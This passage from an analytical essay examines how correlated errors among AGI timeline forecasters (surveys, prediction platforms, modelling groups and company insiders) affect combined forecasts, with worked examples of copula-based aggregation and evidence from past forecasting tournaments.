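Many AGI forecasters can use the same data, such as METR's time-horizon measurements. These estimate the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters who extrapolate from these measurements share any errors in them, but each still has to decide how long a task AGI must be able to complete and whether the trend will continue. Forecasters who follow another person's forecast also adopt that person's answers to those questions.

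Suppose each forecaster's error variance of 0.64 consists of 0.20 from the shared data and 0.44 from their own interpretation, with the interpretation errors independent across forecasters. If ten forecasters work separately from the data, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.49 log-years. If one of them publishes first and the other nine each move halfway to that forecast, the standard deviation rises to 0.59. With an unlimited number of forecasters, the two figures would be 0.45 and 0.56. The shared data account for all of the 0.45, and the increase to 0.56 comes from the first forecaster's interpretation.

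The remedies also differ. Forecasters who followed a published forecast can report what they thought before they read it, or the reader can estimate this by removing the published date's influence, as with the trend line. A set of task lengths has no arrival date to remove until somebody extrapolates it. Asking the forecasters to work alone won't remove an error in the measurements either, so the reader needs forecasts based on other evidence.

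When many forecasts move at once, it also matters whether the shared evidence changed or the forecasters were following one another. If METR corrects a mistake in its measurements, everyone who relies on them should update their forecasts. A hundred people who update because of a famous forecaster's hunch, however, add no evidence beyond that hunch.

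## How strongly the errors of surveys, platforms and insiders are correlated

The example panel gave the platform and the insiders an error correlation of 0.8, and gave the survey a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. Both figures follow from a simple assumption about where errors come from, which is that each source's error is the sum of three independent parts:

$$e_i=c+b_{g(i)}+u_i$$

All sources share the common part $c$. Sources in the same *block*, a group that relies on much the same evidence and assumptions, also share the block part $b_{g(i)}$. The own part $u_i$ belongs to a single source. Suppose these parts account for 30%, 50% and 20% of every source's error variance. Only shared parts can make two errors move together, so the correlation between two sources' errors is the fraction of variance that comes from the parts they share. That is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 within a block and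 0.3 between blocks. In the panel's matrix, the platform and the insiders are in one block and the survey is in another.

In the panel, the error shared by all forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.44 log-years, enough to put every forecast off by a factor of about 1.5. It represents unforeseen events, such as an international pause, a long chip shortage or a sudden breakthrough. If a modelling group's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, a pause wouldn't count as the group's mistake, but it would create an error for a reader who treats those dates as forecasts of what will happen.

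The block part is larger, at 0.57 log-years, or a factor of 1.8. It covers beliefs shared within one community, such as faith in a particular trend line or the view that today's systems lack some essential ability. The own part, a factor of about 1.4, covers individual judgement, carelessness and the quirks of a survey's wording.

Deriving the correlations from shares of variance also saves work and always produces a consistent set. Ten sources form 45 pairs, and a reader who fills in 45 correlations one at a time can easily choose an impossible combination. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62.

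Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, take a similar shortcut by sorting experts into groups with similar knowledge instead of calculating a full correlation matrix. They suspect that experts often don't know what they have in common, so they let an algorithm form the groups from the experts' answers to *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For AGI, the nearest equivalents are questions about AI progress that have since resolved.

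### Similar forecasts and similar errors

Two forecasters who give similar answers may simply both be right. Broomell and Budescu show how to allow for this when there are many questions with known answers. Let $r$ be the correlation between two judges' answers, and $v$ the correlation between each judge's answers and the truth. The correlation that remains once we take out the truth is:

$$\frac{r-v^2}{1-v^2}$$

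They also ran an experiment in which 16 fantasy-baseball players judged the value of unnamed professionals from four or five statistics. The judges' answers had an average correlation of 0.88 in the group that saw the most closely related statistics and 0.61 in the group that saw the least related ones. Across all the judges, the average correlation with the professionals' actual value was 0.66. If every judge had been that accurate, the formula would reduce 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.31. (The resemblance to the panel's 0.8 and 0.3 is a coincidence.) Judges in both groups seemed to agree fairly well, but on this assumption they shared much more error in the first group than in the second. Nobody can do this calculation for AGI timelines, because each source forecasts only one date and the outcome is not yet known.

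People tend to trust agreement among advisers even when the advisers rely on related evidence. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three experiments that varied how closely related the advisers' evidence was. This didn't affect the decision-makers' confidence, which depended more on whether the advisers agreed, how sure the advisers said they were, and how predictable the event seemed.

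Sources can also disagree widely and still err together, as the 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
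|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, yet both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The two groups erred in the same direction as each other in each field, but that direction differed between the fields, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their shared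 errors.

Across all 38 questions, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. This suggests that a good part of each person's error is their own. But most sources of AGI forecasts report the median of many people's forecasts, in which individual errors have largely cancelled out. Suppose 20% of each person's error variance is shared by everyone, 20% is shared within their community and 60% is their own. The errors of two people from different communities have a correlation of 0.2. If we average the forecasts of 100 people from each community, the correlation between the errors of the two averages is 0.49. Error correlations measured between individuals are therefore likely to understate those between a survey and a platform.

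### Recent misses, mostly in one direction

In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the figure reaches 6 hours by the end of December, the three groups' errors will be −0.57, −0.54 and −0.69 on a natural-log scale. Their shared error would be several times larger than the differences between the groups.

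The broadest recent comparison, Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back over 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders expected it to be slightly too fast. Todd's own forecasts on the LEAP panel were more bullish than most, and included a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September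 2026.

Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. If many others hedged the same way, they all made the same mistake without reading one another's forecasts.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found median forecasts close to the results on most benchmarks, including 40% against an actual 40.7% on FrontierMath. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other measures of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones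 and found them "just right" overall. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were correct.

A run of misses in one direction may call for a bias correction rather than a higher correlation, because only the error that remains after that correction belongs in the covariance matrix. The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve over about three years. A single surprise could account for most of the misses, which would leave only one observation of the shared error, too few to estimate its variance. The record supports a positive correlation between expert and superforecaster errors, but there is too little data to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

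Evidence from other fields also suggests that experts' errors are correlated. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a Delft University of Technology database of experts' answers to questions that researchers could check. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's own answers, so an analyst who corrected only each expert's habitual bias would have missed the more common problem. Where experts' errors were correlated, models that accounted for the correlation made better forecasts. The next section covers the size of those correlations.

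### Who reads whom

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked users of two online forums whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar arguments. Few respondents named Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys.

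The sample was small and self-selected, and the favourites have probably changed since. Still, the pattern resembles the star networks of the previous section, with a few centres and many followers. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names deferred to the popular ones, which would make deference more concentrated than it appears. Respondents who answered "Myself" may also overstate their independence, since people absorb the opinions around them without noticing.

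The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also read other sources. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, collected the teams' written reasoning. One team cited Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community as grounds for an earlier date, and thought it might be wise to defer to them somewhat. It also quoted the AI Impacts survey. So this panel of superforecasters had seen a model, a platform's forecasts and a survey before giving its own answer.

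The median superforecaster gave AGI only a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, while the Metaculus median date was 2040, so the superforecasters didn't simply copy other forecasts. The definitions of AGI differed, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Reading a forecast can leave a reader's own date almost unchanged, so a list of what forecasters have read is weak evidence of how much error they share.

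The AI Futures Project is unusual in publishing separate forecasts from colleagues who work closely together. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports changes in two of their forecasts for when AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both were responding largely to the same METR data, yet their medians remained two years apart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had lengthened one estimate partly in deference to the opinions of Lifland and another researcher.

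In August the three medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. METR then reported faster progress at Anthropic, and by 10 November all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the August one, in 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive version of their model had given the acceleration implied by METR's report less than a 4% chance. The forecasters have therefore shared a large error at some point. If METR is right, they were all too late in August, and if it is badly wrong, they are probably all too early now. This shared error belongs to the block part of the error, and only their differences of a year or two come from the own part.

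Some people also contribute to more than one source. Todd sits on the LEAP panel and published an article in 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so a reader can encounter Todd's opinion in both. Nobody seems to have counted how many Metaculus users also work for modelling groups or AI companies, though that count would be especially useful.

AI systems may soon become a new source of correlation between the errors of surveys, platforms and insiders. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. If researchers, platform users and company staff all consult the same few models before giving a date, mistakes in those models will become part of the common error.

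### What insiders know, and what they want

Company insiders' private evidence about unreleased models makes their errors less correlated with everyone else's. Suppose outsiders rely on one public signal, and insiders average it with an equally accurate private signal whose error is independent of the public signal's. The error correlation between an insider and an outsider is then 0.71. Between two insiders at different companies, whose private signals are independent of each other, it is 0.5.

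Shared incentives make insiders' errors more correlated with each other. Leaders of AI companies all gain from persuading investors that AGI is near. The reader can correct for their average exaggeration but will still be unsure how large it is this year. If this uncertainty adds an error with a variance of 0.5 that is the same for every insider, the correlation between insiders at different companies rises to 0.75, and their correlation with outsiders falls to 0.5. The errors of colleagues at one company would be even more correlated, because they also share private evidence.

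The track record fits the idea that insiders err differently. Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker, counts well-known predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as missed. But it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than typical ones.

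The errors of insiders and outsiders can be positively correlated even when insiders are too early and outsiders too late, because correlation depends on how each group's error differs from its usual bias. If insiders are normally twelve months too early but only three months too early in a period of fast progress, the surprise has shifted their error nine months later, in the same direction as everyone else's.

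Inside information also reaches forecasters outside the companies. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts drew on a survey of Anthropic's staff, who estimated their speed-up from AI at about four times, though Kokotajlo thought the true figure was nearer two. In April the group had also given a little weight to company researchers who still expected automation sooner than the group did and said so both publicly and privately. Modelling groups that rely on such information probably share more error with insiders than a survey of academic researchers does.

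### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

A forecast of AGI depends on how far AI still has to go and how fast it is moving. If $D$ is the remaining distance and $v$ the average speed, the wait is $D/v$, and in log-years:

$$\theta=\ln D-\ln v$$

A source's error is therefore its error about distance minus its error about speed. Resolved benchmark questions tell us mainly about speed. If errors of the two kinds are independent, and speed accounts for a share $s$ of each source's error variance, the correlation between two sources is:

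$$\rho=s\,\rho_{\text{speed}}+(1-s)\,\rho_{\text{distance}}$$

Suppose two sources' errors about speed have a correlation of 0.9, because both misjudged the recent trend, but their errors about distance have a correlation of only 0.2. If speed accounts for three quarters of the variance, the overall correlation is 0.73. If it accounts for one quarter, the overall correlation is 0.38.

METR's benchmark probably accounts for only a small share of the error in the LEAP experts' AGI forecasts. Their median date was 2030 for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability and 2050 for AGI, so most of their expected wait comes after anything the benchmark can measure. The benchmark probably accounts for more of the error among forecasters who expect AGI soon after AI automates coding, because they have less time after that point to misjudge. This is another reason to treat surveys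 and modelling groups as separate blocks.

Forecasters may well share an error about how far away AGI is, and no resolved question shows whether they do. If they all underrate some obstacle that benchmarks don't test, all their dates are too early, however well they predict next year's scores. The opposite error is also possible. Forecasts about employment and output succeeded while forecasts about benchmarks failed, which at least suggests that forecasters can make one kind of error without the other.

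Hartley and French note that seed questions have to come from the same field as the question of interest. You can't use two experts' shared knowledge of hamster genetics to predict how they will judge a bolt in a suspension bridge. Benchmarks are much closer to AGI than that, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on risks by 2100. A good short-run record therefore isn't yet a reason to prefer one side's long-run view, though this finding doesn't measure error correlation directly. A reader could reasonably use shared benchmark misses to rule out independence and leave the exact correlation to judgement.

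### A range for each pair

The correlation ranges below are judgements, and either end of any range could reasonably move by 0.1 or 0.2. They apply to the errors that remain after the corrections for definition and bias. Each diagonal entry gives the correlation between two sources of the same type, such as two platforms.

| | Surveys and panels | Platforms | Modelling groups | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
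| **Surveys and panels** | 0.6–0.9 | | | |
| **Platforms** | 0.3–0.7 | 0.7–0.9 | | |
| **Modelling groups** | 0.2–0.6 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | |
| **Insiders** | 0.2–0.5 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.6–0.9 |

None of the correlation ranges reaches 0 or 1. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges with at least three pieces of evidence available are uncorrelated only if they use entirely different pieces and those pieces are unrelated. A perfect correlation requires judges with no random error. They also found that the relationships among the pieces of evidence usually affect the correlation more than how each judge weighs them. The ranges therefore depend mostly on which evidence each group sees. Platforms and modelling groups follow the same public data closely, while a large survey includes many researchers who don't follow it closely.

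The range for surveys and platforms starts at 0.3 because experts and superforecasters missed in the same direction in both 2022 and 2026. The range for platforms and insiders is wide because the arguments conflict. Platform users react quickly to company news, but they can't see unreleased systems and don't share the insiders' incentives.

The example panel's matrix uses the lowest correlation in the range for surveys and platforms and the highest for platforms and insiders, so it probably overstates how separate the blocks are. The midpoints of the ranges are 0.5 for surveys and platforms, 0.35 for surveys and insiders, and 0.6 for platforms and insiders. Using these midpoints lowers the panel's combined median from 8.6 years to 7.3 and barely changes the spread.

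The three-part structure can produce these values if a source may belong to two blocks. If the common part is 35% of each source's variance, the survey and the platform could share another 15%, perhaps from published research, and the platform and the insiders another 25%, from company news and trend lines. That leaves 50% of the variance specific to the survey, 25% to the platform and 40% to the insiders, whose portion includes their private evidence.

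## Copula models for forecasts that are not normal

The normal model uses only a median and a variance from each source, so it can miss the shape of an arrival distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives today's methods an even chance of leading to AGI, and expects it in about 3 years if they do and about 30 if they don't. With a standard deviation of 0.3 log-years around each date, this forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving between 6 and 15 years from now. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance in log-years puts a 30% probability on that range and has its median inside it, at 9.5 years.

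A *copula* is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one and specifies all the dependence between them. With a copula, the reader can keep the shape of each source's distribution, including two peaks or a long tail, and still allow for shared errors.

### Separating shape from dependence

If the survey and the platform each had a long record of resolved forecasts, we could note the percentile of each forecast at which the truth fell. If both sources were calibrated, each one's percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, however skewed or lumpy the forecasts were. We could then plot the survey's percentile against the platform's for each question. If their errors were independent, the points would fill the square evenly. If the two tended to miss in the same direction, the points would cluster around the diagonal that runs from the corner where both forecasts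 were far too late to the corner where both were far too early.

The copula is the distribution of those points. The *copula density*, $c$, measures how crowded each part of the square is compared with an even spread, so a value of 2 means twice as many points as independence would produce. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, start from Sklar's 1959 theorem that any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions and a copula. When the distributions are smooth, the joint density is the product of the separate densities and the copula density.

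Jouini and Clemen (1996), in *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions*, used this to build the likelihood that a supra-Bayesian needs. With a flat prior, their rule is:

$$p(t\mid F_1,\dots,F_n)\;\propto\;c\,[\,1-F_1(t),\dots,1-F_n(t)\,]\times f_1(t)\times\dots\times f_n(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that source $i$ gives to arrival by date $t$, and $f_i(t)$ is the corresponding density. The method combines a complete arrival distribution from each source, using a copula chosen by the reader, into another complete distribution, which can have several peaks. *The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools* (Mitchell, 2013) shows that Morris's joint calibration function reduces to $c$ when each source is calibrated on its own.

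The $1-F$ comes from treating the source's median as uncertain and the arrival date as given. Suppose the platform gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by date $t$, and AGI arrives at $t$. The platform's median was then much too early. If the platform's stated uncertainty is right, only $1-F(t)$, or 10%, of such forecasts would have a median that early or earlier.

*Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, retraces the derivation and finds several assumptions that Jouini and Clemen left unstated or unexplained. One is that a source's own distribution, shifted to centre on zero, describes its errors. Another is that those errors don't depend on the true date. An overconfident source breaks the first assumption, so the reader has to correct its bias and widen its spread before applying the rule. This fits Jouini and Clemen's intention that the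 individual distributions represent bias and precision and the copula represents only dependence.

Save also points out that a copula fitted to the errors rather than the medians should use $F$ where the rule has $1-F$. This makes no difference for the normal and t copulas described below because they treat early and late misses alike, a property that lecture notes from TU Graz call radial symmetry. The Frank copula has this property for two sources but not for three or more. With three sources and moderate dependence, switching from $1-F$ to $F$ can nearly double the weight on dates far later than any of them expects.

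### When everything is normal

If the sources are independent, the copula density is 1 everywhere and the rule reduces to the plain product of the densities.

If each source's distribution is normal in log-years and the copula is normal as well, the rule gives back Winkler's answer. Let $y_i=(\theta-x_i)/\sigma_i$ be the distance from source $i$'s median to a candidate value $\theta$, in standard deviations, and let $R$ be the matrix of error correlations. The product of the densities is then proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 y'y)$, and the normal copula density is:

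$$c=\frac{1}{|R|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,y'(R^{-1}-I)\,y\right)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents and cancels the $I$, leaving $\exp(-\tfrac12 y'R^{-1}y)$. This is Winkler's likelihood, because dividing each error by its standard deviation turns $\Sigma$ into $R$. Mitchell notes that in practice the reader sets the variances in Winkler's model, perhaps from past errors, whereas the copula rule uses each source's stated spread without adjustment.

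### Frank, normal and t copulas

Jouini and Clemen recommended the Frank copula, whose single parameter, $\delta$, sets the dependence for every pair of sources. *Frank copula is minimum information copula under fixed Kendall’s τ* (2024) supports this choice with the argument that, among all two-variable copulas with a given rank correlation, Frank's adds the least information beyond that correlation.

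The single parameter is a serious limitation for AGI forecasts because it can't represent blocks, such as the platform and the insiders in the example panel. Clemen and Reilly therefore proposed the normal copula, which accepts a full correlation matrix and works with distributions of any shape.

The t copula also takes a full correlation matrix, and adds a parameter, the degrees of freedom, for how often extreme errors occur together. Suppose we calculate the probability that the platform's error is among its most extreme 1% on the late side, given that the survey's is. Under the normal and Frank copulas, that probability shrinks towards zero as we replace 1% with ever smaller fractions. Under a t copula with four degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 25% with a correlation of 0.5, and at 8% even with a correlation of zero.

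AGI forecasters could plausibly err in this way. Survey respondents, platform forecasters and insiders may disagree about ordinary matters, such as how fast companies will adopt AI, yet all be wrong by decades if today's methods stop improving. But nobody has the data to choose the degrees of freedom.

### Asking for a correlation

The shape of a distribution affects the ordinary correlation coefficient, so copula models usually start from a *rank correlation*, which depends only on the order of the values. One kind, Kendall's tau, comes from a probability that people can try to judge directly. Take two cases at random. If the survey's error is later in case A than in case B, how likely is it that the platform's error is later in case A as well? If that probability is $P$, then:

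$$\tau=2P-1,\qquad \rho=\sin(\pi\tau/2)$$

The second equation converts $\tau$ into $\rho$, the correlation in the normal copula. If $P$ is two thirds, $\tau$ is one third and $\rho$ is 0.5, the midpoint of the range suggested earlier for surveys and platforms.

Clemen and Reilly warn that the question is harder to answer for one-time events such as the extinction of a species or global warming. The arrival of AGI is also a one-time event, so the reader has to imagine two separate worlds, each with its own arrival date, survey and platform, and then compare the forecast errors across the two worlds.

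They also tested whether people can judge correlations. In a pilot study, 58 business students judged the correlations between three pairs of stock returns, which were actually 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The students were off by about 0.25 on average, whether they answered a question like the one above, estimated a percentile or stated a correlation directly. They underestimated the highest correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two later experiments and found that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. For AGI forecasts, the imaginary worlds are therefore probably best used to check a correlation that was estimated more directly.

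How much such errors matter depends on how the reader will use the result. Clemen and Reilly describe a model of colorectal cancer in which Lacke combined experts' distributions with Jouini and Clemen's rule. Lowering the correlation from 0.90 to 0.50 did not change the ranking of the best four screening policies. An error that would noticeably change an arrival distribution can still leave a ranking of a few options the same.

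### Two skewed forecasts on a coarse grid

The table below replaces the normal distributions of the example panel's survey and platform with invented ones. The medians are still about 20 and 7 years, but the platform's distribution now has a long late tail, even on the log scale. Each row covers one doubling of the wait, so all the rows are equally wide in log-years, and with a flat prior the reader can multiply the percentages directly.

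All three copulas have the same rank correlation, a Kendall's tau of one third. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 for the normal copula and for the t copula with four degrees of freedom. For the Frank copula, it corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 3.3, using a formula from RDocumentation. Each multiplier is the copula density at the middle of its interval.

| Years away | Platform | Survey | Frank multiplier | Normal multiplier | t multiplier |
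|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5% | 1% | 3.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 2–4 | 20% | 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4–8 | 30% | 12% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 8–16 | 20% | 23% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 16–32 | 12% | 30% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 32–64 | 7% | 18% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 64–128 | 4% | 9% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 128–256 | 2% | 3% | 3.2 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

In the row for 8 to 16 years, the platform gives 55% to earlier dates and 20% to the interval, so the middle of the interval is at the platform's 65th percentile. It is at about the survey's 28th. The product of the two sources' percentages for the interval is 20 × 23 = 460, and the Frank multiplier of 0.80 reduces that to 370. The same calculation for every row gives a total of 1,640, so this interval gets 370/1,640, or 23%, compared with 32% under independence. The multiplier is below 1 because the copula, like Morris's calibration function, lowers the probability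 of dates between the forecasts of sources that tend to err together.

| Method | Median | More than 32 years | More than 64 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product (independence) | 12.0 years | 12% | 3% |
| Frank copula | 12.8 years | 20% | 7% |
| Normal copula | 12.7 years | 19% | 8% |
| t copula | 13.9 years | 22% | 10% |
| Winkler's model, normal curves fitted to the quartiles, correlation 0.5 | 12.4 years | 14% | 3% |

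The Frank and normal copulas give medians less than two months apart and similar late tails. Using either one instead of assuming independence matters much more, because it at least doubles the chance of a wait longer than 64 years. The shape of the forecasts matters about as much. Winkler's model uses the same correlation as the normal copula but gives a 3% chance of a wait that long, compared with the copula's 8%. Most of that gap comes from the platform's forecast, which gave those dates 6%, while the normal curve fitted to its quartiles gives them 2%.

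### Zeros and tails

The rule multiplies densities, so if any source gives a date zero probability, the combined forecast does too. Manifold's market has no years after 2049, so its distribution, read literally, rules out 2050 and everything later. The LEAP experts give those years half the probability, conditional on AGI arriving this century. A chief executive who said AGI was certain to arrive within five years would likewise rule out every later date.

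The reader can prevent this by giving every source some probability on every date, but has to guess how much, and the guess changes the answer. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) compares the rule to a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low values and insensitive to high ones. Suppose the platform had given 1% instead of 4% to the interval from 64 to 128 years. Few forecasters could defend one of those figures over the other. A simple average of the two sources would fall from 6.5% to 5%, but their product would fall by three quarters.

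The copula can make the problem worse. The Frank multiplier in the example can't exceed about 3.4 at the extremes, while the normal and t multipliers grow without limit. If we evaluate the t multiplier three quarters of the way through the last interval instead of at its middle, the chance of a wait longer than 64 years rises from 10% to 13%, while the Frank result barely changes. The analyst's guess about the tails can therefore change the result noticeably with forecasts such as LEAP's.

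### Tests with long records

Mitchell tested copulas in simulations with two calibrated forecasters and 150 past outcomes from which to estimate the dependence between them. A combined forecast failed if it was detectably worse than the best possible one. When the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.67, an equally weighted linear pool failed in 58% of the simulations and a logarithmic pool in 50%, while combinations using four different copulas failed in 3% to 12%. When the correlation was close to zero, the copula combinations failed in 60% to 74% of the simulations, about as often as the logarithmic pool, which failed in 71%.

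Mitchell also combined the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 1993 to 2011 with a simple forecast based on average inflation. For forecasts about a year ahead, the best combination used a copula that allows extreme errors to be more strongly linked in one direction than in the other. Both forecasts missed badly in the same direction during the 2008–9 recession, but their large errors in the other direction came at different times. Mitchell fitted and scored the copulas on the same data, which favors the more flexible ones.

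None of the three copulas in the worked example can represent that pattern for a pair of sources. Errors about AGI could well be lopsided too, since a sudden breakthrough would surprise nearly everyone at once.

### Tests on expert panels

Expert panels rarely have records as long as Mitchell's, and copulas have done worse on such panels. Kallen and Cooke used 28 panels that had answered questions with known answers for researchers at Delft. They tested 26 for independence by recording whether each expert's median was above or below the truth, and rejected independence in 12. They thought this was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected.

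Their table supports a different reading. The test rejected independence in 12 of the 14 panels that answered at least 14 questions, and in none of the 12 panels that answered fewer. Kallen and Cooke noticed this pattern, and the simplest explanation is that the panels with fewer questions had too little data to reveal any dependence.

They then applied Jouini and Clemen's rule, with a Frank copula, to two of the panels. In one, eight experts in a nuclear-safety study estimated how released material disperses, and their above-or-below records had an average correlation of 0.55. In the other, five investment managers forecast office rents in Dutch cities, and the average correlation was 0.32. These correlations are lower than the ones used elsewhere for AGI sources because they are calculated only from the direction of each miss. If the errors were normal and unbiased, 0.55 and 0.32 would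 correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.76 and 0.48.

The calibration score in the table below is the probability that a perfectly calibrated method would have a mismatch at least as large as the observed one, so higher is better. The information score is higher for narrower distributions.

| Panel | Method | Calibration | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | Frank copula | 0.0001 | 2.5 |
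| Nuclear safety | Equal-weight average | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Office rents | Frank copula | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Office rents | Equal-weight average | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The copula produced much narrower distributions than the average did, and the truth fell outside them too often. Two panels are weak evidence, and the Frank copula applied the same dependence to every pair of experts. Kallen and Cooke expected the normal copula to do better. But the rule also used the experts' stated spreads without correcting them, and multiplying several overconfident forecasts gives an even more overconfident result, even with a better copula.

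Save ran a much larger test, using 47 studies with 446 experts and 548 questions. For each question, Save fitted the methods to the study's other questions and compared their predictions with the true answer. The table shows the average gap between the probabilities each method gave and how often the true answer fell where the method predicted.

| Method | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|
| Save's model, with bias correction and a normal copula | 1.8 percentage points |
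| Equal-weight average | 2.8 |
| Average weighted by past performance | 3.2 |
| Plain product of the densities | 4.7 |
| Jouini and Clemen's rule with a Frank copula | 7.9 |

Jouini and Clemen's rule did worse than the plain product, which ignores dependence. According to Save, its distributions were too wide, whereas in Kallen and Cooke's two panels they were too narrow. This may be because Save estimated the dependence separately for each study, from about a dozen questions. On questions left out of the fitting, the Frank copula described the experts' errors less well than an assumption of independence 56% of the time, which Save interprets as a sign of overfitting.

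Save's own model first estimates from past questions how each expert tends to err, including habitual overestimation and overconfidence, and then joins the corrected errors with a copula. Replacing its normal copula with independence changed the results little, so most of the gain came from correcting the individual experts. The comparison with other methods slightly favors Save's model, because Save chose its settings using the same 47 studies.

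Save suggests that modelling dependence added so little either because dependence between experts doesn't matter much for the predictions, or because it does matter but is too hard to estimate from the available data. The second explanation seems more likely. Kallen and Cooke detected dependence in nearly every panel with enough questions, and Wilson's earlier study of Delft panels found that allowing for it improved forecasts where errors were correlated.

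For AGI forecasts, the Delft results suggest working on bias and overconfidence first, because a copula can't correct forecasts that are individually wrong. If dependence is real but hard to measure, Save suggests simulating several possible dependence structures and seeing how much the results vary. A reader of AGI forecasts can do this without any track record.

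## What goes wrong when the correlation matrix is wrong

Nobody can measure how strongly AGI forecasters' errors are correlated, so any correlation matrix a reader uses will be *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from the true one. A misspecified matrix can give the sources the wrong weights, which shifts the combined median, and it can make the combined forecast too certain or too uncertain. Some mistakes in the matrix cause only one of these problems, and a mistake that moves the median by years can leave the spread nearly right.

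Let $A$ be the error covariance matrix the reader assumes and $\Sigma$ the true one. The reader calculates the weights $w$ from $A$ and reports the variance that goes with them, but the errors follow $\Sigma$:

$$V_{\text{reported}}=\frac{1}{\mathbf 1'A^{-1}\mathbf 1},\qquad V_{\text{true}}=w'\Sigma w$$

Since $w'Aw$ equals the reported variance, the gap between the two is:

$$V_{\text{true}}-V_{\text{reported}}=w'(\Sigma-A)\,w=\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,(\Sigma_{ij}-A_{ij})$$

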